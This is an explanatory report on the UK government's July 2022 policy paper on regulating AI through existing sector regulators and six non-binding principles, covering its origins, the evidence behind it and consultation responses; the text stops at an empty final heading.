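# The UK's July 2022 policy paper "Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI"

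## What was the July 2022 paper, and why was it written?

*Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, published by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport on 18 July 2022, set out the UK government's plans for regulating artificial intelligence (AI). Existing regulators, such as those for data protection and medicines, would each apply six non-binding principles to AI in their own field. The government did not propose a new AI regulator or, unlike the European Union (EU), a general AI law. It asked for comments by 26 September and expected to publish a white paper, a firmer set of proposals, in late 2022. The white paper came out in March 2023.

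The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) led the work. Its Secretary of State, Nadine Dorries, presented the paper to Parliament and signed the foreword. She hoped to make Britain the best place in the world to start and expand an AI company, and thought "proportionate, light-touch and forward-looking" regulation would help. The cover does not name the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS). But the web version, which DCMS had online by that same morning, adds a foreword by the BEIS Secretary of State, Kwasi Kwarteng, that is not in the print laid before Parliament. Kwarteng linked the plan to investment and to a target of raising research spending to 2.4% of GDP by 2027. Responses went to the Office for AI, the government unit responsible for AI policy, at a DCMS address.

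The paper is a command paper, numbered CP 728. According to The National Archives' *Types of parliamentary paper*, ministers lay command papers before Parliament, nominally by command of the sovereign, when the papers set out major initiatives that Parliament will want to know about. Command papers include white papers, major strategies and consultation documents, and command paper status does not give them legal force.

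A policy paper of this kind tells the public what ministers are considering. This one included a call for views, but ministers were free to ignore the replies. By contrast, Inner Temple Library's *FAQs researching parliamentary publications* describes white papers as fully considered statements of policy or proposals for legislative change, which often precede a bill, though a government can still drop what it has proposed. Regulators would have had a new legal duty towards AI only once Parliament had passed a bill and it had become an Act. The UK government's press release of 18 July, *UK sets out proposals for new AI rulebook*, made the principles sound binding by saying that regulators "must apply" them, but DCMS wrote in the paper itself that they would "not necessarily translate into mandatory obligations".

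DCMS presented the plans as unfinished. It subtitled the paper "An overview of the UK's emerging approach", and Dorries wrote of "emerging thinking". The paper served much the same purpose as a green paper, the British name for a consultation on proposals still being developed, although DCMS did not use that term.

### Origins in the AI strategy and in Brexit

The government had preferred to rely on existing regulators since 2018, when it agreed with a House of Lords committee that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate" and that regulators in each sector were best placed to judge what their own field needed. Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, treat this as the first explicit national position on AI governance. They say it signalled to departments and regulators that they were responsible for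 governing AI within their own jurisdictions.

Brexit then gave the position a political purpose. In July 2021 Oliver Dowden, Dorries's predecessor, published the Plan for Digital Regulation (formally *Digital Regulation*). Dowden expected to take "a deregulatory approach overall, whilst safeguarding consumer protections", and described leaving the EU as a chance to set the path for other countries. If ministers judged that they had to intervene, they would first consider non-regulatory measures such as technical standards. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, a taskforce on regulatory reform had made more than 100 recommendations a month earlier. DCMS cited that taskforce in the 2022 paper as a source of the government's thinking on proportionate regulation.

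The commitment to a white paper on AI came in September 2021, in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *National AI Strategy* (2021), a ten-year plan with a joint foreword by Dorries and Kwarteng. The Office for AI was to set out a national position on regulating AI "in early 2022". The strategy contained several arguments for leaving AI to the sector regulators:

- The harms that AI causes are often older harms in a new form, and the line between AI and other software keeps moving.
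- A single law could not settle the detail of every use.
- Regulators could respond to individual harms faster than the government could agree on a regime for the whole economy.
- AI arrives together with other changes, such as the dominance of large online platforms, and its own effect is hard to isolate.

DCMS acknowledged, however, that regulators might contradict or duplicate one another. It also feared that data protection law would dominate AI regulation, and that international standards bodies would overtake any national effort. It therefore promised to test the 2018 position against alternatives. The main options were to remove existing burdens, keep the sector-based approach, or add AI principles or rules that would apply across sectors.

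The government seems to have been leaning towards light regulation while these options were still open. techUK (2021), a trade body for technology companies, reported that the DCMS minister Chris Philp expected the eventual position to keep "regulatory intervention to a minimum". In January 2022 the UK government's *The Benefits of Brexit* (2022) promised digital rules "more agile and lighter-touch" than the EU's. It also listed the development of a "distinctive, pro-innovation approach" to AI regulation under the heading "Our Achievements so far", although the government did not publish such an approach until July.

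The government did not publish a white paper in early 2022. *Regulate to innovate* (2021), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, had called the timetable ambitious and regulation the missing link in the UK's AI strategy. It also noted that the EU and China already had draft rules. The July 2022 paper was a preliminary document that combined two of the strategy's options by keeping the sector regulators in charge and adding a layer of common principles above them. In it, DCMS moved the white paper to the end of the year but did not explain the delay.

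### The law as it stood

In 2022 the UK had no law written specifically to regulate AI, only what DCMS called a "patchwork of legal and regulatory requirements built for other purposes". A regulator is a public body that supervises a subject or an industry, using powers that mostly come from Acts of Parliament. Its remit is the subjects and organisations it has authority over. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) deals with personal data wherever anyone uses it, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) deals with discrimination across the economy. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) each supervise one sector. AI falls within a regulator's remit when someone uses it for a purpose the regulator already supervises.

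Of the existing laws, data protection law applied to AI most broadly. The UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018 have specific requirements for automated decision-making, and they cover the use of personal data to train an AI system. But many AI systems use no personal data, as DCMS had pointed out in the AI strategy, and these laws do not cover them. Equality law applies if the use of an AI system leads to discrimination, whatever data the system uses. Medical device rules can cover diagnostic software, and financial regulation can cover a bank's models. On the day the paper was published, the government also introduced a Data Protection and Digital Information Bill to amend data protection law.

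Devolution adds further differences in regulation. Westminster sets data protection law for the whole UK, but the devolved governments are largely responsible for health. The rules on access to patient data for developing AI therefore differ between the four nations, as Roberts and colleagues explain. In Scotland, the EHRC shares its human rights remit with the Scottish Human Rights Commission.

Some regulators had already begun to address AI. The ICO had issued guidance on AI and data protection, guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people they affect, and a toolkit for assessing risk. In September 2021 the MHRA began a programme to revise its requirements for software and AI as medical devices. The EHRC was slower, making AI a strategic priority only in March 2022. Roberts and colleagues found that it produced no guidance on AI between 2018 and 2021.

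Regulators had also begun to work together. In 2020 the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the communications regulator Ofcom set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which the FCA joined in April 2021. In spring 2022 the forum published two research papers, one on the harms and benefits of algorithms and one on how to audit them. Membership is voluntary, and neither the EHRC nor the MHRA had joined.

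### Four problems

DCMS argued that this growing activity, "voluntary, regulatory and quasi-regulatory", was itself creating difficulties. The first it listed was a lack of clarity. Parliament had passed the relevant laws without AI in mind, so whether and how they applied was often open to interpretation, and small firms may have no lawyer to interpret them. DCMS gave the example of an unnamed start-up whose customer-service product is built on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text that produces content from a short prompt. The company hopes to move into legal, financial and perhaps medical advice, but uncertainty about the rules holds it back. Its leaders assume that compliance will be expensive, although nobody there has yet established what it would cost.

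Regulators' remits can also overlap, so several may oversee the same use of AI for the same reason. Fairness is the clearest example, and DCMS had already described it in the 2021 strategy. Algorithmic bias can raise questions about discrimination under the Equality Act, personal data under data protection law, and fair treatment of customers under FCA guidance. A lender that scores loan applicants with an AI model could face all three, each with a different standard of fairness.

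The third complaint was inconsistency, both in regulators' powers and in how far they have started to use them. The ICO can fine an organisation that breaks data protection law, but the EHRC has no such power over one that breaks equality law. According to DCMS, the EHRC can instead pursue damages in judicial review proceedings. If a company's recruitment tool mishandled applicants' data and discriminated against some of them, the company could therefore be fined for the first breach but not the second. DCMS accepted that some of these differences are justified. Guidance cannot remove the others, because a new power to fine would require legislation.

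Last, DCMS wrote that there "may" be gaps, meaning risks that existing law handled badly or not at all, but it did not review existing legislation to find them. It mentioned the need for better explanations of AI decisions, weak incentives for developers to put safety first, and uncertainty over who is responsible when something goes wrong. For example, when software controls a self-driving car's speed and direction, it is no longer obvious that the person in the driving seat should be responsible for a crash. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended shifting responsibility towards manufacturers and operators. DCMS also noted a wider concern about the effect on democracy of deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images or recordings of real people.

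### How good was the evidence?

The evidence for this diagnosis is uneven and mostly in the footnotes. The most prominent figure is that 70% of surveyed businesses wanted more information to help them with the "often complex legal requirements around data collection, use and sharing". It comes from the *AI Barometer*, a 2021 study by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body. DCMS also cited this study for its statement that stakeholders find the law ambiguous.

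The survey result concerns data law, not AI regulation. The two are related, because developers train many AI systems on personal data and a firm that is unsure about data law will often be unsure about AI rules too. But a business can also want more information about a law that is already clear. The figure gives some support to the complaint about clarity, but none to those about overlaps, unequal powers or gaps. DCMS also did not give a sample size or separate small firms from large ones, although it was most worried about small firms.

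Two other footnotes offer weaker evidence. In one, DCMS cited a public survey in which 31% of respondents feared that the benefits of data and AI would not reach everyone equally, which is a worry about distribution more than about regulators. In the other, it noted that Meta blamed unclear rules when it announced in November 2021 that it would shut down facial recognition on Facebook. That is Meta's own explanation, and DCMS did not say whether the rules were British. The same footnote mentions IBM's withdrawal of facial recognition software for uses such as mass surveillance, which many people would not count as a loss.

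The paper's case on overlaps and inconsistency is stronger. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) have different powers in law, which anyone can check. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, published an independent report on the same day as the paper. According to the UK government's summary, the report found that regulators needed to coordinate more closely over AI.

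The argument is weakest where it links these faults to economic damage. DCMS warned that they risked "limiting growth and innovation", but it also reported that the UK ranked first in Europe and third in the world for private investment in AI companies in 2021, with $4.65 billion, which it attributed partly to the quality of British regulation. Both claims can be true if the confusion did little harm while the industry was young but would do more as AI spread. However, the paper contains no estimate of investment already lost.

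## How was AI to be regulated without an AI law?

Because DCMS planned to rely on existing regulators and common principles, regulators and businesses first needed a shared idea of what counted as AI.

### Defining AI by two characteristics

The European Commission used a fixed definition of AI to set the scope of the AI Act it proposed in April 2021. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU proposes new artificial intelligence regulation* (2021) describes an early draft, under which software would count as AI if it used a technique on an annexed list, such as machine learning, and could generate predictions, recommendations, decisions or other outputs for objectives that people had set. DCMS accepted that a fixed definition helps to harmonise rules between countries, but thought it would miss the variety of AI's uses and that this "lack of granularity" could hold back innovation. DCMS gave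 no example of a product that the EU's wording would wrongly cover.

The opposite course was to leave AI undefined and let regulators decide what to cover. This would be the most flexible option, but businesses and the public might not know which systems the rules applied to. Courts might also end up defining AI case by case, with different results in different sectors.

DCMS preferred a compromise in which the government would name the core characteristics of AI, and regulators would write more detailed definitions for their own fields and update them over time. DCMS argued that it did not need a detailed definition that worked everywhere, because it meant to regulate the use of AI and not the technology itself.

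The paper identified two characteristics of AI, adaptiveness and autonomy. An adaptive system has learnt at least part of its task from data, rather than only following instructions that a person wrote. It counts as adaptive whether its training ends before release or continues afterwards. Its results are hard to explain because they depend on patterns that people cannot easily see. If a lender uses a model to reject a loan application, the lender may be unable to say why, and the decision may reflect an error or bias in the training data.

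Autonomy can make it unclear who is responsible when a system causes harm, because an autonomous system can make decisions that nobody expressly intended and that nobody is controlling at the time. DCMS had self-driving cars in mind, but it also classed language models as autonomous because they write at length from a short prompt with little oversight from the user. It proposed that systems with both characteristics should be in scope. A program that calculates benefit payments from rules its programmers wrote would presumably fall outside, however serious its mistakes.

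The compromise brings back some of the inconsistency that DCMS feared from having no definition. *Consultation on UK AI regulation* (2022), published by the law firm Osborne Clarke the day after the policy paper, called the compromise a "no definition" definition. The firm liked that it left room for future techniques, but warned that businesses would struggle with inconsistent definitions. It also noted that Parliament had already defined AI once, for the investment controls in the National Security and Investment Act 2021.

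A loose definition of AI is less of a problem under the UK plan than it would be in the EU, where the proposed AI Act's definition would help decide who had legal duties. In the UK, those duties would still come from existing law, most of which applies to a lender or a device manufacturer whether or not its software counts as AI.

### Four design features and no central list of risks

DCMS wanted the framework to be context-specific, pro-innovation, risk-based, coherent, proportionate and adaptable. "Context-specific" meant that regulators would judge AI by how people used it and whom it affected. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes this as governing AI at the point of use without regulating the technology or its infrastructure. Fields with their own arrangements, such as defence, could keep them.

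"Pro-innovation and risk-based" meant that regulators should concentrate on "real, identifiable, unacceptable levels of risk" and leave low or hypothetical risks alone. DCMS expected them to set thresholds above which extra requirements would apply, and to consider innovation and competition when enforcing the rules. Grouping hypothetical risks with low ones is questionable, because a harm that has not happened yet can still be grave. DCMS planned to scan for long-term risks but did not explain how real a risk had to become before a regulator should act.

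DCMS relied on the common principles and on cooperation between regulators, for example through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, to keep regulation coherent. It wanted the system to be "simple, clear, predictable and stable", but also proportionate and adaptable. Regulators would consider guidance or voluntary measures first, and the government could revise the principles without going to Parliament. These aims partly conflict, because a company deciding whether to invest may find rules less predictable if they are easy to revise.

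The EU, by contrast, had drawn up central lists of AI practices to ban and systems to treat as high-risk. Mayer Brown's *UK Government proposes a new approach to regulating artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022) explains that the Commission's proposed bans included certain uses of real-time remote biometric identification. High-risk systems would have to pass a conformity assessment and meet strict requirements. DCMS proposed no bans and left regulators to decide which uses needed tighter control.

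The paper rejected a fixed list for three reasons. Applications that look alike can carry very different risks in different settings, so a single list would over-regulate some of them. The list could also go out of date quickly, and central government would lose the benefit of regulators' knowledge of their own fields.

To support its point about context, DCMS cited *Expert opinion*, a paper by the legal scholar Lilian Edwards (2022) for the Ada Lovelace Institute. Edwards gave the example of a facial recognition system that a developer could sell either to control entry to prisons or to watch shoppers for targeted advertising. Nobody can assess the risk of such a system without knowing how it will be used. She also called the EU's lists arbitrary, because the Commission had not justified them with criteria that anyone could review.

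But Edwards wanted more regulation than the Commission had proposed, including published criteria for high risk, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, and a way for affected people to complain. Edwards's paper also explicitly left open whether one general law or separate sector rules would be better. DCMS could fairly cite it against a fixed list, but not in support of light-touch regulation by sector.

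A list of high-risk systems, like the EU's, also has some advantages. Edwards reports the Commission's argument that providers gain certainty if they only have to check whether their system is on the list. The EU could also add to its list, since the draft included criteria for adding new systems within the existing categories. DCMS conceded that its own approach "offers less uniformity than a centralised approach" and offered the cross-sectoral principles as a remedy.

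### The six principles

DCMS based the principles on those that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, had adopted in 2019 with British involvement. It called them "early proposals" and worded them as instructions:

- "Ensure that AI is used safely." Every regulator, not only those in obviously dangerous fields such as healthcare, should assess how likely AI is to threaten safety in its area. The requirements should match the actual risk and be comparable with those for products that do not use AI.
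- "Ensure that AI is technically secure and functions as designed." In normal use, a system should reliably do what its makers intend and claim. Developers should test its functioning, resilience and security, and use relevant, representative and good-quality data, but only as far as context and proportionality require.
- "Make sure that AI is appropriately transparent and explainable." Regulators could require information about a system's purpose, its data, its logic and who is accountable for it. They would have to take account of confidentiality and intellectual property. DCMS thought that in most settings an unexplained decision posed no substantial risk.
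- "Embed considerations of fairness into AI." Organisations should be able to justify decisions with a large effect on people's lives, such as those about insurance, credit or jobs, and the data behind them. Each regulator would define fairness for its own field and decide where it was relevant, "which it may not always be".
- "Define legal persons' responsibility for AI governance." An identifiable person or company must always be accountable for what an AI system does and legally liable for it.
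- "Clarify routes to redress or contestability." The use of AI should not take away people's ability to contest an outcome. Regulators should introduce proportionate measures to protect that ability in "relevant regulated situations".

The transparency principle includes the paper's strongest measure. DCMS wrote that, in some high-risk circumstances, regulators might prohibit decisions that nobody can explain. Its example was a tribunal in which someone has a right to challenge the logic of an accusation. DCMS did not say which regulator would impose such a ban on a tribunal, or under what power.

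The principle on responsibility has the fewest caveats but is probably the hardest to carry out without legislation. It requires someone to be liable, without specifying whether that should be the company that built a model, the one that adapted it or the one that used it. A regulator can explain in guidance who is liable under current law, but moving liability from one party to another usually takes a statute or a court ruling.

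DCMS also said it did not intend the principles "to create an extensive new framework of rights for individuals". A person treated unfairly by an AI system could not sue for breach of the fairness principle and would still need a claim under, for instance, equality or data protection law. The contestability principle would likewise protect an existing ability to challenge decisions, not create a new one. One of the main protections of this kind is Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Mayer Brown noted that the data protection bill introduced on the same day as the paper would amend that article.

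### From principles to requirements

DCMS gave only an outline of how its approach would work. The government would publish the principles without putting them into law, and might add guidance for regulators on terms such as risk and proportionality. Regulators would identify and rank the risks in their own fields. They would then decide "if, when and how" the organisations they supervised had to show that they had considered or complied with a principle. If an organisation broke existing law, the regulator could still use its ordinary powers.

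The main argument for regulating AI without a new law was speed, because the government could publish the principles, see how they worked and change them as the technology changed. As an example of what guidance can do without a new law, Roberts and colleagues cite the College of Policing's national guidance on how forces in England and Wales should use live facial recognition under existing data protection and human rights law. But they add that guidance protects people only as well as the legislation it is based on.

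Regulators would have had no legal duty to apply the principles and no general deadline for doing so, though DCMS was still considering whether any high-risk areas needed an agreed timetable.

DCMS also admitted that many regulators, "but not all", had enough flexibility in their powers to implement the principles. Regulators differed in the kinds of rules they could make and in their enforcement powers. DCMS would therefore consider updating some regulators' powers and remits, though it saw no need to make them equal across regulators.

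DCMS acknowledged that not all regulators had the necessary skills, and suggested that they share experts and bring in staff on secondment from companies and universities. The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, commissioned by the Office for AI, supports this with interviews across regulators of different sizes. Many were at an early stage with AI and had trouble recruiting and keeping specialists. The existing forums for cooperation covered only some regulators and lacked secure funding. The Institute recommended a shared hub at an independent centre of AI expertise. It fits that description itself, so it has an interest in the remedy, though DCMS also acknowledged the problem.

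DCMS wrote that it saw no need for legislation "at this stage" but could not rule it out. An Act might become necessary to update regulators' powers, make regulators coordinate or set up new institutions. The government would create new powers over a particular use of AI only in exceptional cases, where nothing else could address a high-impact risk. Osborne Clarke took this openness to legislation as a sign that the government had not yet fully analysed the gaps in existing law, and thought the plan might amount to a "watching brief".

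### The start-up, step by step

DCMS used its example of the start-up with a language-model product to show how the framework would help a company expand into legal, financial and perhaps medical advice. Regulators would tell the company what they expected of its technology and internal processes. They could also publish joint or coordinated guidance on which licences it needed, which standards it had to meet and whether a named person had to take responsibility. The company would then spend less on lawyers and more on its product.

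The model is clearly within scope. It is adaptive because it has learnt from data, and autonomous because it writes its replies without a person approving each one. What the company has to do next depends on the kind of advice it gives.

In finance, the start-up would deal with the FCA, which has strong enforcement powers and rules that hold named senior managers accountable. Customers of regulated firms can also take complaints to a free ombudsman. Existing law would therefore support the principles on responsibility and redress.

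The FCA's later experience supports the idea that businesses mainly needed guidance. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA's board, found the overall framework sound. Respondents wanted clarity on how to apply it to AI, not a different system. But Mills warned that because the FCA regulates activities, general-purpose AI tools could influence people's financial decisions without clear oversight. About 26% of consumers trusted such tools for financial advice, and few knew that the formal routes to compensation would not apply. The review's first recommendation was to secure and adapt the boundary of FCA regulation.

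Whether a product that gives medical advice is regulated as a medical device depends on what the company claims it is for. The medical regulator, the MHRA, explained this in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device*, published in March 2023, shortly before the white paper. It said that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but a model that a company adapts or markets for medical purposes probably is. The company would then need clinical evidence that its product was safe and worked as intended.

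This is close to what DCMS had hoped for, since a regulator used short guidance to clarify an old law. But the guidance did not make compliance easy. The MHRA warned that a company building on someone else's model may be unable to get the documentation that medical device standards call for. Edwards had identified the same difficulty in the EU's proposal, noting that a business that buys a model usually cannot inspect the training data or make the supplier change anything. DCMS wrote that the principles would apply to any actor "in the AI lifecycle" whose activities created a risk that regulators thought needed managing, but did not explain which regulator would deal with the company that built the model.

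DCMS called all three fields "regulated domains", but the label fits legal advice least well, because people can give much of it without being authorised. Legal Futures' *Case for review of reserved activities is growing, says new LSB chief*, a report of a speech in early 2026, lists the six activities that the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves for authorised people: advocacy, litigation, conveyancing, probate, notarial work and administering oaths. A start-up that explains tenants' rights or comments on a contract may do none of these. It may then have no legal regulator to turn the six principles into requirements for legal advice.

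Four years after the paper, that guidance was still mostly missing. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*, published in June 2026, reported that standards written for consumer AI legal tools were "almost entirely absent", and that 58% of related standards were non-binding guidance with no means of enforcement. The 58% figure comes from a review of 234 documents from eight jurisdictions (Legal Services Board, 2026), so it does not measure British standards alone. People in Britain who use an AI legal tool directly may have neither the professional oversight nor the complaints process that a solicitor's clients have.

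### Gaps outside every remit

The start-up's three markets show that the principles' usefulness depends on the kind of gap. When a law already covers a product but nobody has explained how, a regulator can solve the problem with guidance, as the MHRA did. If a regulator covers the subject but lacks the power to act, the principles can guide its aims but cannot give it that power. Where no regulator has authority, the principles have no effect, because they work only through regulators. DCMS partly acknowledged these limits by promising to consider whether gaps in regulators' coverage needed "a more targeted solution".

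A defender of the plan could reply that very few uses of AI fall outside every regulator's remit. The ICO can often act on data protection, and the EHRC on equality, where there is no sector regulator. The start-up's legal product would still have to comply with equality and consumer law, and with data protection law if it handled personal data.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) tests this reply. The Institute asked the law firm AWO to assess three hypothetical cases under the white paper's version of the framework, assuming Parliament also passed the government's data protection reforms. AWO rated the chance that a regulator would prevent the harm as medium for an AI system that used biometric data to assess mortgage applicants, largely because the FCA was involved. It thought prevention was unlikely for a system that managed shifts at work, because this would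 depend on the ICO and the EHRC. It thought prevention was very unlikely for a benefits advice chatbot run by the Department for Work and Pensions, because this would depend on the ICO alone.

AWO concluded that the ICO and the EHRC could not reliably protect people from harm by AI. They lacked the powers, money and information to do so, and had not always used the powers they had. These are one firm's legal judgements on hypothetical cases, commissioned by an organisation that wanted stronger regulation. But they are consistent with what DCMS had admitted about powers and skills, and the 2022 plan had fewer firm arrangements for supporting regulators than the version AWO examined.

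The Ada Lovelace Institute lists several familiar areas that have no dedicated regulator: recruitment and employment, retail, and central government work such as administering benefits and detecting tax fraud. DCMS itself included job applications among its examples of where decisions should be fair.

Cooley's *UK's new pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), another law firm's note, pointed out that DCMS did not list the Office for Product Safety and Standards among the regulators responsible, although safety was the first principle. That office was reviewing product safety law separately, so the omission may mean only that the government had not yet coordinated the two pieces of work.

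Roberts and colleagues warn that if regulators apply the principles differently, businesses may look for the sectors with the lightest regulation. They say this is most likely with general-purpose systems, which companies can use in many sectors. DCMS's start-up could sell legal advice first because it would face fewer checks there than in finance or medicine. To change that, Parliament would have to widen an existing regulator's remit or create a new regulator.

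## What did respondents support, and what did they object to?

DCMS invited comments on the paper for ten weeks, until 26 September 2022. It asked six questions:

- What are the main problems with the current approach to regulating AI, including gaps, overlaps and contradictions?
- Do you agree with a context-driven approach delivered through existing regulators, and what are its benefits and disadvantages?
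- Should there be cross-sectoral principles, do the proposed ones cover the common risks, and what is missing?
- How should the government put the approach into practice and coordinate regulators' guidance?
- What difficulties will businesses face if they operate in several countries?
- What data could show whether the approach is working?

DCMS did not ask directly whether the principles should have legal force or whether adaptiveness and autonomy were the right tests for AI, but respondents raised both points. The paper's second question also combined two separate ideas, since a respondent could think that context matters without trusting the existing regulators to judge it.

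### Support without numbers

More than 130 stakeholders replied, and officials met 39 stakeholders to hear their views in detail. They included start-ups, large technology companies, researchers, regulators, lawyers, unions and the devolved administrations. The government summarised the replies in an annex to the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (UK government, 2023). The annex reported "strong support" for context-specific regulation by existing regulators, which many respondents thought would encourage innovation. But they wanted more practical detail, particularly on how much risk was acceptable, how firms would comply and how the framework would remain coherent.

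The government gave no figures for any of these views. It referred to "many", "some" or "a small number" of stakeholders, so readers cannot tell how many respondents thought the principles were unenforceable.

Some organisations published their own responses, which contain the reasoning behind views that the government summarised in a sentence or two. These responses are not a representative sample, because regulators, professional bodies and campaign groups often publish theirs, while small companies have little reason to.

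The responses mostly bear out the claim of broad support. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) agreed in its response of 26 September that regulating AI according to the context in which it is used was sensible, and thought businesses would benefit from dealing with regulators they already knew. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, which represents computing professionals, found the proposals "broadly welcome".

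Industry was even more supportive. In *Our response to the UK Government's plans on AI Regulation* (2022), the AI company Faculty argued against general rules while the technology was still changing. The trade body techUK welcomed the approach on the day DCMS announced it. But in *Government proposals for UK AI regulation* (2022), its director of technology and innovation, Sue Daley, urged ministers to finish the white paper because companies were already adapting to other countries' plans.

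### Could regulators enforce the principles?

Open Rights Group, which campaigns for privacy and free speech online, criticised the non-binding principles in its *ORG response to the DCMS policy paper*. It argued that the plan was contradictory because DCMS expected regulators to apply the principles but did not want to give them the legal basis that regulators need to justify their actions or enforce anything.

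This objection is overstated where a regulator already enforces a relevant law and only has to explain it, as the MHRA did in its guidance on language models. It is much stronger where no existing law covers the harm.

The group also rejected the assumption that loose rules help innovation. It argued that people accept new technology when they trust that it will not threaten their rights, and that weak enforcement lets offenders undercut businesses that obey the law. It cited the government's statutory guidance on regulators' duty to promote growth, which makes the same point about unfair competition.

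The ICO, in *The Information Commissioner's response to DCMS's AI Regulation Policy Paper*, supported the approach but warned that calling the principles non-statutory could confuse industry and the public. Several of them were already law for anyone who develops or uses AI with personal data. Article 5 of the UK GDPR requires fairness and transparency, and Article 22 gives people ways to contest certain automated decisions. A company might therefore read in a government document that fairness was voluntary when the ICO could fine it for unfair processing. The ICO asked for a detailed analysis of which existing laws gave effect to each principle.

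The ICO had an institutional interest in arguing that the AI uses of most public importance would run on personal data, because that would put it at the centre of AI regulation. DCMS had worried about this outcome in the 2021 AI strategy. But the legal point is correct regardless of the ICO's motive.

ICAEW argued that businesses with little money and many competing priorities may put off anything voluntary, and that one or two prominent failures could then damage trust in AI generally. It wanted regulators to clarify and enforce minimum standards in the short term, while giving firms time to prepare. The CMA, in *The Competition and Markets Authority's response to DCMS Policy Paper*, favoured a light touch while AI applications were still developing, but called a "backstop" of robust and proportionate enforcement essential and asked for suitable powers. Parliament had not yet legislated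 for the CMA's new Digital Markets Unit.

The government kept the principles non-statutory at first, but in response to these concerns it said it might later place a duty on regulators to have due regard to them.

### The dispute over Article 22

The ICO and Open Rights Group disagreed most clearly about the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill's change to Article 22 of the UK GDPR. The existing article allows organisations to make fully automated decisions with significant effects only in certain cases, such as when the person has given explicit consent.

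The bill would have replaced this general restriction with a right to safeguards. A lender could have let software reject loan applications without first showing that an exception applied, as long as it told applicants about the decision and let them challenge it and ask for a human review. Tighter limits would have remained for decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

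The ICO supported the government's intention to reframe the article and welcomed clearer rules on using personal data to reduce bias in AI systems. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank at a law firm, told DCMS that restrictions on sensitive data can make it harder to prevent bias, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CIPL Responds to UK DCMS Proposed Approach to Regulating AI*. For example, a lender that is not allowed to record applicants' ethnicity will struggle to check whether its model treats ethnic groups differently.

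Open Rights Group thought the government had broken a promise. In an earlier consultation on data law, ministers had recognised the importance of Article 22. They had also promised that the AI white paper would address requests, including one from the ICO, to extend the article's protection to partly automated decisions. Instead, they were narrowing the article through the bill while planning a white paper with no binding rules. The group said Article 22 would now apply only to decisions using sensitive data, but it did not mention the safeguards that would have covered other automated decisions.

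Those safeguards do not fully resolve the objection. The existing article requires an organisation to justify automating a decision before it does so, whereas the bill would more often have left the person affected to notice a bad decision and contest it afterwards. That is harder for someone with little time or legal knowledge.

Unions had a similar worry about workers. The government listed them among the respondents to the 2022 call but did not report their views separately. After the white paper came out, the TUC (the national federation of trade unions) complained in April 2023 that ministers were refusing to regulate AI properly while using the data bill to weaken existing protections. It said this would leave workers more exposed to unscrupulous employers, and that regulators lacked the resources to do their jobs.

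### Who would coordinate the regulators?

Respondents said they lost time and money when it was unclear which regulator was responsible for a technology. Some criticised how regulators shared information. Many wanted help settling conflicts between aims, such as collecting more data to reduce bias and collecting less to protect privacy.

BCS expected problems when several regulators covered the same AI system but interpreted fairness differently. It also asked how regulators such as the ICO and Ofcom would handle the extra work. AI systems change often, so a regulator may have to review the same product repeatedly, and Ofcom was already facing new duties under the Online Safety Bill.

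ICAEW doubted that borrowing staff from companies and universities, as DCMS had suggested, would solve the skills shortage for long. It said regulators would need enough expertise to judge the competence of the firms they supervised, including those that audit other companies' AI. ICAEW also pointed out that regulators use AI, for instance to detect suspicious trading, and asked who would oversee that.

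ICAEW used the collapse of London Capital & Finance, an investment company, to show how a problem can fall between regulators. The Financial Conduct Authority regulated some of the company's activities but not the mini-bonds it sold, and some investors lost their life savings. The case did not involve AI, but it illustrates the risk that customers will assume a regulator protects them because it supervises the company, even when the product is outside the regulator's remit.

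ICAEW wanted a central body to keep a shared register of AI risks, check that regulators were consistent and perhaps take complaints from people who did not know which regulator to approach. Other respondents preferred to build on existing arrangements. The law firm Burges Salmon suggested a cooperation forum for AI regulators, modelled on the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The trade body techUK called for a larger DRCF in *DP5/22*, a 2023 response to financial regulators in which it restated its advice to DCMS. It also wanted the government to publish a review of overlaps and gaps in existing rules.

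The two regulators preferred to run cooperation themselves. The CMA praised voluntary forums such as the DRCF and described its close work with the ICO on Google's plans to replace third-party cookies, where competition and privacy could conflict. The ICO said that regulators themselves had to lead genuine cooperation, and that it already chaired an AI working group of 27 regulatory authorities. Both had practical experience of cooperation, but they were also members of the DRCF and had reason to prefer that forum to a body above them.

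According to the government, some respondents thought the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum was well placed to coordinate AI regulation, while others questioned its suitability or said it would need more staff. Others proposed a new "Centre for AI Governance" or making an existing regulator the lead. The government then examined the regulators most likely to encounter AI and found that some were well prepared and others wanted help. It chose to set up central functions inside government rather than create a new AI regulator.

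BCS expected that businesses would also lack capacity. It imagined a logistics company that tells its understaffed IT department to make sure the personnel department's AI system complies with new rules. The IT staff have no data science expertise, no authority over the managers who use the system and no direct line to the board, so the company fails to comply. BCS wanted regulators to introduce requirements gradually and help firms improve their governance. It said that many small organisations had responded to the GDPR by keeping as little data as they could, and so lost lawful opportunities to use it.

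### Tools that only advise

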